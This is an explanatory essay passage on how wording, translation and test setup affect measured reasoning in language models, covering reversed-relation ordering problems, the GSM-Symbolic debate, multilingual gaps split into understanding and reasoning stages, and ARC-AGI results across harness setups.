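On the original versions, GPT-4.1 drops from second place to fourth and Qwen3.5-27B rises from third to first. A developer who tested only one pair of words would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model handles orderings better.

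GPT-4.1's drop comes partly from a bias toward answering yes. It answered yes to 78% of the original left/right problems, when the correct answer was yes for half of them. Together with its accuracy of 70.9%, this implies that it got about 99% of the "yes" problems right but only about 43% of the "no" problems. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both did better on the matched left/right problems, and GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B score almost the same when averaged over the original and matched versions. So the new ranking depends on sentence form as well as vocabulary.

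The same numbers can distort a trend. GPT-5 is the later of OpenAI's two larger models in the table. Going from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 looks like an improvement of 9.5 points on the original left/right problems, 1 point on the original front/behind problems, and a decline of 2.7 points on the matched front/behind ones. All three comparisons use the same hidden orders. (GPT-5 was also working at minimal effort, so none of them shows what it could do at its best.)

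Reshuffling the sentences had little effect on the larger GPT models' scores. Reversing the relation in every sentence, while keeping the sentences in the same order, lowered GPT-4.1's score by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. These models therefore have trouble mostly with reversed relations, and much less with reordered sentences.

Jiang and Zhai gave the two Qwen models 31 vocabularies in all. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 79.6% on words for positions in a line, such as "ahead of" and "behind", and 87.2% on comparisons such as "older" and "taller". Two vocabularies used invented words. The same model scored 87.1% with "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than". With "vorpward of" and "morpward of", it got only 54.6% of the matched versions right, barely better than guessing, although the problem stated that one was the reverse of the other. No model they tested did well with these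 two words.

The difference is probably grammatical. Anyone who knows English knows that if Amy is more zorbic than Bob, then Bob is less zorbic than Amy, whatever "zorbic" means. Nothing in the form of "vorpward" and "morpward" shows that they are opposites, so a solver has to apply the stated rule to each reversed sentence. Formal linguistic competence normally makes this extra inference unnecessary, so the low score could reflect weakness in either linguistic competence or inference.

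Misleading words can cause a different kind of error. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave each model a table that replaced digits and signs with words, then an addition that read as a normal request. In one case, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's v3 always recognised that they had a sum to do. The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek's r1, sometimes answered the apparent question or got confused. All four models are now old, and there were only five sentences of each kind, but the result is a warning against assuming that training in reasoning also makes a model better at working out what the task is.

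### More reasoning and longer lists

Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4 on the front/behind problems at four levels of reasoning effort to see what reasoning adds. The model's reasoning traces were longer at higher levels.

| Effort | Up to 1,024 people, original | Up to 1,024 people, matched | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
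| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

With up to 1,024 people, high reasoning effort almost eliminates errors in both versions. At 2,048 people, it raises accuracy on the original wording from 67.0% to 94.0%, but on the matched wording the model does slightly worse than with no reasoning. The model didn't reach a length limit, since none of its answers was cut short.

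Jiang and Zhai don't attribute the drop in the model's performance between 1,024 and 2,048 names to length alone, because the wording changed at the same point. In this experiment's shorter lists, the reversed sentences all described one stretch at the far end of the line. At 2,048 names, the program decided separately for each sentence whether to reverse it, so the two forms were mixed unpredictably along the line.

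The shorter matched lists were also relatively easy. When the reversed sentences came from all along the line, as they did in the comparison of six models, GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 74.9% of the matched versions right instead of 82.6%. So the problems behind the 99.4% and 65.0% scores differ in two ways, and a list of 1,024 with scattered reversals would help show which difference matters.

Wording can affect how much reasoning a problem takes even when it doesn't affect the final answer. With reasoning on and a limit of about 24,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Qwen3.5-27B was almost always right when it finished. But it failed to finish about 13% of the original problems and about 21% of the matched versions. If a tester counts unfinished answers as wrong, part of the effect of wording will look like a limit on reasoning.

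### Understanding the problem and solving it

Jiang and Zhai draw on a distinction that the cognitive scientist Stenning and the logician van Lambalgen make in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science*. Reasoning to an interpretation means working out what a problem is about and what logic governs it. Reasoning from an interpretation means drawing conclusions once that is settled. Stenning and van Lambalgen argue that psychologists can't ignore the first stage, which people often go through without noticing.

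Even the simple line problem has such a stage. A reader has to assume that everyone faces the same way. If people could face in any direction, Amy could be in front of Bob, and Bob in front of Carla, without Amy being in front of Carla. The reader can work out who stands where only after settling on a single line.

These stages correspond roughly to L and R in the earlier formulas, and the first requires judgement as well as language. Someone who counts that judgement as reasoning, as Cheng and colleagues do, will count many errors caused by wording as reasoning failures.

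Pairs of answers can't show which stage failed, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. If a model goes wrong when "Carla is in front of Dan" is reworded as "Dan is behind Carla", it may have misread "behind", or it may have read it correctly but failed to reverse the relation, which is a small deduction. On short lists, Jiang and Zhai could often read the right answer from Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity while the model said yes to nearly everything, so it may also have understood and solved the problem but failed to use the result.

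They also admit that the question allows a shortcut. The person at the front appears in only one comparison, so a model can answer by finding that sentence, without linking it to any other. A longer list has more text to search but doesn't necessarily require more inference steps. GPT-4.1's decline between 4 and 1,024 people is therefore poor evidence of a limit on how many steps it can reason through.

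A second experiment in the same work makes that shortcut harder to use. Models read a set of rules about made-up words and decide whether a conclusion follows. One version words the rules as "If a and b, then c" and the other as "c holds whenever a and b hold". Even when the conclusion doesn't follow, the set contains a rule that ends in it, so finding that rule isn't enough to answer correctly. With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four percentage points of chance on the original wording. Each model's overall accuracy differed by less than two points between the two wordings, yet each got one version right and the other wrong in 18% to 32% of pairs. Jiang and Zhai didn't repeat identical prompts here, so some of this inconsistency will be random.

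Testing the stages separately gives more direct evidence. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested models on translating sentences into logical notation and, separately, on judging whether a conclusion follows. Ordinary language models were good at judging and much weaker at translating, while recent reasoning models did well at both. This suggests that reasoning models have also improved at turning words into logical structure. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may understand a sentence without being able to write it in logical notation.

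Jiang and Zhai's results show that wording can change a comparison, but they don't show how large the effect is in the best current systems. By the time their work appeared in October 2026, AI companies had released stronger models than any in it, and the six models in the first table did hardly any reasoning.

### The earlier dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Researchers had already argued over a similar experiment with word problems. In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In another test, the researchers added details that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on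 Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the new versions without such details and 63.1% with them. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

The evidence from the new names and numbers has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. For one of them, phi-2, the effect also disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that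 it had trouble with calculation rather than with working out what to calculate. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't significant under earlier critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

The test with irrelevant details raises the question of interpretation again. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the original problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for the rerun. Across all 945 problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But many of the details were ambiguous, such as a second price for the same item, and a sensible reader might have used them. On the 117 problems that GPT-5.5 judged free of this fault, accuracy fell by at most two points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

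Much of the original drop may therefore have come from models assuming a detail was relevant because the problem mentioned it. If that is a failure, it is a failure in the reasoning used to interpret the problem. The filter is a weak point, though, because a language model chose which details counted as irrelevant and may have kept the ones that language models find easy to dismiss. A second model, using the same labels, would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%. The drop disappeared with its selection too, but human judges would be a better check.

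Plain rewording matters much less on these problems. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, paraphrased the same 100 GSM8K problems without changing the numbers. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini fell from 98.0% to 96.5% on a measure that gives more weight to heavier rewording, and none of the other three models lost more than four points. A paraphrase of a shopping problem usually preserves the relations between the quantities, whereas Jiang and Zhai's matched versions reverse relations, which gives the solver more work.

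## The same mathematics problems in ten languages

Translating a problem replaces every word but keeps the mathematics, so it is a harder test of understanding than Jiang and Zhai's rewordings. AI systems usually score lower in languages for which they had little training text. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this gap comes from misreading the problems or from reasoning badly about them. One small reasoning model got 96.5% of a set of school problems right in English but only 29.3% in Swahili. When the researchers supplied a correct English translation, its Swahili score rose to 88.0%, so most of that gap came from misreading the problems. The result is less clear for a second model, partly because the test contains bad translations. The strongest systems of 2026 have much smaller gaps on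 problems like these.

### Three stages and two interventions

Reasoning models tend to write their traces in English, even when they answer in the language of the question. Kang and colleagues therefore divide the work into three stages. The model first understands the question, which here means putting it into English, often explicitly at the start of the trace. It then reasons in English, and finally writes the answer in the original language.

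An error at the first stage can lead to a wrong answer even if the later steps are correct. In one Korean problem, a candle gets 2 centimetres shorter every hour, and the task is to find how much shorter it gets between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, misread "candle" as "matchstick" and "every hour" as "every minute". It converted the four hours to 240 minutes, multiplied by 2 and got 480 centimetres instead of 8. The arithmetic was correct, but someone who saw only the final answer could have blamed the error on bad mathematics.

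To measure how much such errors matter, the researchers intervene at two stages, understanding and answering. At the understanding stage, they begin the trace themselves with the benchmark's English version of the question and a statement that the solution will follow from it. The model still sees the original question, and continues the trace from there. At the answering stage, they take the answer from the trace instead of the final response, so a model that finds 8 in English and then garbles it in Korean still gets credit. They don't intervene in the reasoning stage, and attribute the rest of the gap to it.

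The problems come from two benchmarks with the same questions in every language. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains mathematics problems at four levels, from school exercises to olympiad questions, with 125 problems per level in each of 18 languages. Kang and colleagues use the three levels called low, medium and high. They also use 257 science and mathematics questions from a shortened version of *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an exam-style test. Their ten languages are English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of training text; Thai and Bengali, which have less; and Swahili and Telugu, which have little.

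### Splitting the gap for Swahili

Write S0 for a model's unaided accuracy in some language, SU for its accuracy with the translation, ST for its accuracy when the answer comes from the trace, and SUT for its accuracy with both. The gap is the distance between S0 and the model's unaided accuracy in its best language. Kang and colleagues split it like this:

understanding = ½ × [(SU − S0) + (SUT − ST)]

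answering = ½ × [(ST − S0) + (SUT − SU)]

reasoning = gap − understanding − answering

If either of the first two comes out negative, they set it to zero.

Qwen3-4B's four accuracies on PolyMath's low set in Swahili are 29.3%, 88.0%, 31.7% and 90.1%. The model's best language is English, at 96.5%, so the gap between English and the first Swahili figure is 67.2 points.

understanding = ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = ½ × (58.7 + 58.4) ≈ 58.6

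answering = ½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = ½ × (2.4 + 2.1) ≈ 2.3

reasoning ≈ 6.4

Understanding therefore accounts for about 87% of the gap.

Each of the first two formulas averages two measurements of an intervention's effect, one made without the other intervention and one made with it. This is a simple case of what economists call a Shapley decomposition. The two measurements nearly agree in the Swahili example but differ a lot for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For that model, taking the answer from the trace adds 1.1 points without the translation and 11.8 points with it, because a trace that begins with a misread question seldom contains a right answer.

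The same numbers also fit the earlier both-needed formula, which multiplies the chance of understanding a problem by the chance of solving it once understood. If the translation guarantees understanding, the model solves 88.0% of the problems it understands. Its unaided score of 29.3% then implies that it understood 29.3/88.0 of the Swahili problems, or about one third. This assumes that the problems it understood were no easier to solve than the rest. They were probably somewhat easier, since short, plain questions tend to be easy both to understand and to solve, so the model probably understood slightly less than a third.

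### Harder problems and wordier problems

If Qwen3-4B also reasoned worse about Swahili problems, one would expect harder problems to bring this out. They don't. These are its Swahili results on all four sets, with the parts of the gap worked out by the same formulas:

| Problem set | Unaided | With translation | Best language, unaided | Understanding | Answering | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
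| PolyMath, low | 29.3 | 88.0 | 96.5 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| PolyMath, medium | 45.6 | 67.5 | 74.7 | 22.4 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| PolyMath, high | 28.8 | 50.4 | 53.9 | 21.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| MMLU-ProX, shortened | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 20.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

The part left over for reasoning stays small throughout. The model does better in Swahili on the medium problems than on the low ones, although the medium ones are much harder in English. The both-needed formula suggests why, since it implies that the model understood about 33% of the low problems, 68% of the medium ones and 57% of the high ones. Kang and colleagues report that ordinary language makes up 88%, 46% and 61% of the material in these sets once they remove formulas and numbers. The model seems to have understood more of the problems in sets with less ordinary language, so a score in "Swahili mathematics" depends heavily on how much Swahili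 the problems contain.

*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the medium-level result to more languages. Qwen3-4B scored only 37.1% in English, half of what it scored for Kang and colleagues, so the test conditions evidently differed. But translation again raised its score, from 20.3% to 36.0% in Zulu and from 20.8% to 33.6% in Yoruba.

### Model size and a misleading trend

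Kang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on the low set. The last column gives the result of the both-needed formula.

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili with translation | Implied share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 | 80% |

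From the smallest model to the largest, the Swahili scores increase tenfold, while the English scores increase by five points. Most of the Swahili improvement comes from understanding, which rises more than sevenfold, while accuracy with the translation rises by about a third. Someone who followed only the Swahili scores would mistake most of that improvement for a gain in mathematical ability. These models differ in size, not age, but scores from a series of models released in successive years could lead to the same mistake.

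How well a model understands a language also seems to explain which languages it does badly in. The researchers had five models translate ordinary sentences into English and had GPT-4.1 grade the translations from 0 to 100. They then compared these grades with each model's low-set accuracy in each language, as a fraction of its accuracy in its best language. Across all the models and all ten languages, the correlation was 0.951.

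*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extended PolyMath to 18 more languages, including Amharic, Tatar and Upper Sorbian, and found a correlation of only 0.45 between translation quality and mathematics scores for some of the 27 models it tested. This figure is not directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' figure. *PluraMath* used raw accuracy, which also varies with how good each model is at mathematics, and cut off the models' output at about 2,000 tokens, whereas Kang and colleagues allowed over 32,000. Many models reached the limit before they had finished reasoning, so their scores partly depend on how briefly they reason.

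### Language load in school mathematics tests

Pupils who are still learning the language of a test face a similar difficulty. *Final Report of Language Background as a Variable in NAEP Mathematics Performance* (Abedi, Lord and Plummer, 1997) examined results from the 1990 and 1992 rounds of a national American mathematics test. It found that 13- and 14-year-olds who mainly spoke another language at home scored lower. The relationship was stronger on questions with longer, more complex wording, much as Qwen3-4B lost most on the wordiest set.

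That comparison can't separate the effect of language from everything else that differs between the two groups of pupils, but changing the wording of the questions can. Abedi and Lord (2001) found that simpler wording raised pupils' mathematics scores. Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2010), in *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, later ran a larger test of the idea for the US Department of Education. In each class, about half the pupils, randomly chosen, got mathematics questions in the original wording, and the rest got them in simpler language. Education Week (2010) reported that the simpler wording helped pupils learning English the most. It helped other pupils with weak English skills less and made virtually no difference to pupils who were proficient.

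The last result makes the study persuasive, because proficient pupils should have gained too if the rewriting had accidentally made the mathematics easier. Kang and colleagues' English scores provide a similar check, since the "translation" at the start of the trace just repeats the question when the problem is in English. Qwen3-4B's English score fell by 1.3 points on the low set, stayed at 74.7% on the medium set and rose by one point on the high set. So the large gains in Swahili don't come from seeing the question twice or from the encouraging opening.

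### How far to trust the split

The translation might also help because it puts the problem into the language in which the model reasons best. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) compared models that read a non-English question and reasoned in English with models that had to reason in the question's language. The second group did worse, and the difference was greatest on tasks that need many steps, such as mathematics. But this can't explain most of Kang and colleagues' gain, because their models were already reasoning mainly in English before the researchers intervened.

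The finding is therefore limited to models that reason in English. If a developer made Qwen3-4B reason in Swahili, for example so that Swahili speakers could check its work, its reasoning might well get worse, and we couldn't predict from the split by how much. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning in English usually gives more accurate answers, but that models sometimes mistranslate a question they would have got right in its own language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) swapped reasoning traces between languages and found that their quality varies substantially with the language of the prompt. A poor trace could result from misreading the question or from weaker reasoning.

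Memory could also explain the gain, because the low set derives from GSM8K, whose English problems have been public since 2021. The English text might prompt the model to recall a solution. Kang and colleagues also tried machine translations by GPT-4.1, which may differ from the original wording. With these, Qwen3-4B still got 85.3% in Swahili, only 2.7 points less than with the benchmark's English, so recall of the exact text is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

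The part of the gap attributed to "reasoning" is harder to interpret, because it includes everything the two interventions don't fix. This matters more for the second main model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In Swahili it scored 78.7% on the low set unaided and 88.8% with the translation, compared with 96.0% in English. By the formulas, understanding accounts for 9.6 points of the gap and reasoning for 6.9. In German it scored 85.6%, and the translation didn't help, so nearly the whole 10-point gap counts as reasoning.

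Kang and colleagues conclude that understanding is the main source of the gap in most cases. They weight languages by the size of the gap and leave out those whose gap isn't statistically significant. Understanding accounts for about 71% of Qwen3-4B's total low-set gap across the nine languages other than English, but only about 28% of gpt-oss-20b's. On the medium and high sets, it accounts for more than 80% of gpt-oss-20b's gap in Swahili.

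Faults in the German problems are a more likely explanation for gpt-oss-20b's much worse results on them than weaker reasoning, since the model reasons about them in English. PolyMath's low set draws on MGSM, a translation of 250 GSM8K problems into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found many errors in MGSM in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, while the German version asks how many are. In another, "every second glass" is cheaper, but this was translated as "each additional glass". Scoring programs also misread correct answers, such as a French answer in which two thousand was written as 2.000.

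After Peter and colleagues corrected the problems and the scoring, gpt-oss-20b's gap between English and German shrank from 5.6 points to 0.8, while the gap between English and Swahili shrank only from 22.0 to 18.4. Faults in the test therefore probably explain most of the model's apparent weakness at reasoning in German, but it does have difficulty with Swahili.

Bad translations can also inflate the part attributed to understanding, because the intervention gives the model the original English problem. If the Telugu version has a mistake, the English version removes it, and the formula counts the resulting gain as a failure of understanding. The machine translations give a rough idea of how often this happens, since GPT-4.1 worked from the Telugu text and would usually have carried the mistake over. The benchmark's English raised Qwen3-4B's Telugu score by 17.8 points, and the machine translation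 raised it by 10.6. Some of the 7.2-point difference will come from GPT-4.1's own errors. For Swahili, the two gains were 58.7 and 56.0 points, so translation mistakes probably explain little of the gain in the main example.

An evaluator can sometimes spot misunderstandings without a reference translation. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier on Qwen3-4B's internal state at the end of each trace, and it flagged questions the model had probably misread. Translating only the flagged questions, about a fifth of the total, raised average accuracy on the low set from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating every question gave 89.4%. Researchers have also narrowed the gap without translation, for instance by removing language-specific signals inside a model.

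### The gap in the strongest models

All the models in Kang and colleagues' study are small. On MGSM, GPT-5 at first appeared to have a large gap as well, with 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Flaws in the problems and scoring caused almost all of that gap. After correcting them, Peter and colleagues got 99.6% and 98.4%. Across the languages tested, which included Swahili and Telugu, GPT-5's best and worst scores differed by 1.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.0. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because the team picked problems that most strong models got wrong and retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them.

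Newer models do about as well in languages that MGSM doesn't cover. For *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate the problems into Southeast Asian languages. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% in English, 96.5% in four languages with plenty of text, such as Indonesian, and 96.4% in eight with little, such as Khmer and Lao. If it still had trouble understanding languages with little text, it should score lower in them than in the other four, so the three-point gap with English may again reflect translation or scoring. The older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.2% in English, 78.3% in the first group and 36.2% in the second.

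Some of the errors Han and colleagues examined are plainly language errors. In Ilocano, spoken in the Philippines, *lawas* means "week", but in the related language Cebuano it means "body". Several failed traces turned a question about weeks into one about physical health.

*MGSM-Pro* (2026), which varies the problems so that memorised answers don't help, reports less favourable results. GPT-5 averaged 84.4% in languages with plenty of text and 64.5% in those with little. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked in the top three for languages with little text but twelfth for those with plenty, which is strange if the scores reflect only understanding and mathematics. Trouble with translations or answer formats could be part of the reason, given how much Peter and colleagues' corrections changed the French scores.

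School problems are also too easy to reveal much about the best systems, which get nearly all of them right. *PluraMath* has harder problems, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2% in four major languages and 15.7% in the 18 added ones. But it wrote fewer than 400 tokens per problem on average, including its reasoning, so these scores don't show how large the gap between languages is when it reasons at length. Hämmerl and colleagues also found that asking for reasoning in English or translating the problem back into a major language rarely helped. This is weak evidence against Kang and colleagues, because the back-translations came from an older translation program and many of the other models ran into the 2,000-token limit.

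Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest public models, at 99.2% of its English score in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba on a broad test of knowledge. Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's smallest current model, reaches 94.0% in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. An earlier version of the page, which used a different translation of the test, listed older Claude models at 64.7% to 89.5% in Swahili and 46.1% to 78.9% in Yoruba.

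Larger gaps between languages persist in other kinds of work. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), leading models translated text through other languages and back, and quality dropped sharply for languages with little available text. Translation requires a model to write the language as well as read it, while a mathematics problem with a numerical answer requires little writing in that language. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents, most of Claude Opus 4.7's gap remained at both of the high reasoning settings tested.

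The gap matters most in comparisons with older, weaker models. Google's PaLM-540B averaged 55% across MGSM's languages in 2022, and recent models average over 90%. Some of that increase probably comes from better understanding of Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, but the average doesn't show how much. Comparing only English scores would remove most of this effect, though older models could misread English problems too.

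## Puzzles with few or no words: the ARC-AGI tests

If a problem has no words, a system can't misread its wording or fail because of a bad translation. The ARC-AGI tests use coloured grids and small games instead of sentences. The AI researcher François Chollet devised them, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs them. On the second of the three tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Better reading of English can explain very little of that rise. The third test is harder to interpret because Astra's score is either 70.3% or 100%, depending on the software that connects the model to the games.

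### A puzzle made of grids

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have the same format. Each puzzle shows pairs of grids, usually two to six, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives some typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest structure.

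Here is a tiny invented puzzle of the gravity kind, with a digit for each colour and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1           Example 2           New grid
0 3 0     0 0 0     2 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 4
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     8 0 0  →  2 0 0     0 1 0  →  ?
5 0 0     5 3 0     0 0 0     8 0 0     0 0 6
```

Coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom row or another coloured cell. In the new grid, the 1 falls to the bottom row and the 4 lands on the 6, so the answer's rows are 0 0 0, 0 0 4 and 0 1 6. Real puzzles are larger and have less familiar rules, but they require no more reading than this one.

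People find the ARC-AGI puzzles manageable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is solvable without training, but not that a typical person would solve them all.

### Games without instructions

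ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. In a game called cd82, one action rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover both, notice a small picture in the top left corner, and work out that the aim is to copy it. To do that, the player must line up the container before dipping it.

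The score depends on how many actions the player takes as well as on whether it finishes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

At launch, the human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs twice as many actions scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more toward the score.

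Because of the square, the scores can't be read as shares of games solved. A system that finishes every level with four times the human number of actions scores about 6%. If it cuts that to twice the human number, it scores 25% without solving any more levels. ARC Prize also planned to stop an AI at five times the human count, so any completed level earns at least 4%. Models that scored below 1% overall must therefore have completed very few levels, probably early ones. The average person doesn't score 100% either. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

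### How a language model takes a wordless test

A language model usually receives the grids as text, written out row by row with a character for each cell. It writes its answer grid in the same form or, in a game, names its next action. Testers can also send pictures to models that accept them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* from images alone.

Writing a grid as text makes a puzzle harder. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are about 30 characters apart in the text. A puzzle with three pairs of full-sized grids and one new grid contains 6,300 cells, and the model has to keep track of which ones touch. If the test is meant to measure reasoning, this difficulty is irrelevant in Messick's sense, though it comes from the layout instead of the wording.

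For strong models, the layout doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a strategy built by hand for ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 97.1% on a game the strategy's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A model that couldn't read the frames should have failed at both games.

Language still enters these tests through the model's own reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and their reasoning traces. Both models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris and Pong, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, reasoned that an object in the middle might be the ball, and made no progress. The wrong idea came from the model's training data,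 since the game contained no misleading words.

GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, wrote very differently, in a shorthand that it made up as it played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows examples such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which stands for a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Using such notes takes little English grammar, but it takes skill at putting a situation into symbols and reading them back later.

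The ARC-AGI tests therefore give the test-taker almost no language to read. But solving them doesn't show that a language model can reason without language, because the model does much of its reasoning in writing.

### Scores from 2020 to November 2026

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. By November 2026, several models had scored 98.5%.

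Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. That December, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, the highest of any commercial model ARC Prize had verified. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on 17 November.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share a format. o3 solved three quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so it could evidently read grids as text, and its 3% on ARC-AGI-2 was mostly due to the harder rules. (The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one ARC Prize tested in December.) If o3 could already read the format, most of the later rise to 95.8% must have come from models getting better at finding and applying rules. Few of the scores discussed so far support that conclusion as directly.

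The rise in scores may reflect practice with grid puzzles as well as better general reasoning. Chollet noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. The private puzzles use different rules, so o3 couldn't recall the answers, but it had been trained on many puzzles of the same general kind.

ARC-AGI-3 has a shorter and more confusing record. ARC Prize now tests some models with two setups, which it calls Standard and Provider Adapter. These are the main results, in percent:

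| Model | Date | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.4 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2 | 97.7 (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |

The Standard figures for the last two models and for Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72% for the same model without naming the setup. This is probably an adapter score, because the page's figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores.

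That page puts all the ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column, including scores from different setups. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July with the Standard setup, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September with the adapter. The scores are 92 points apart, but 37 of those points came from the change of setup. With the Standard setup both times, the rise was 55 points in less than two months, which is still very fast progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for launching GPT-6 with the higher figure.

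### What the adapted setup changed

Over the summer, OpenAI had traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's surprisingly poor performance to memory (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves.

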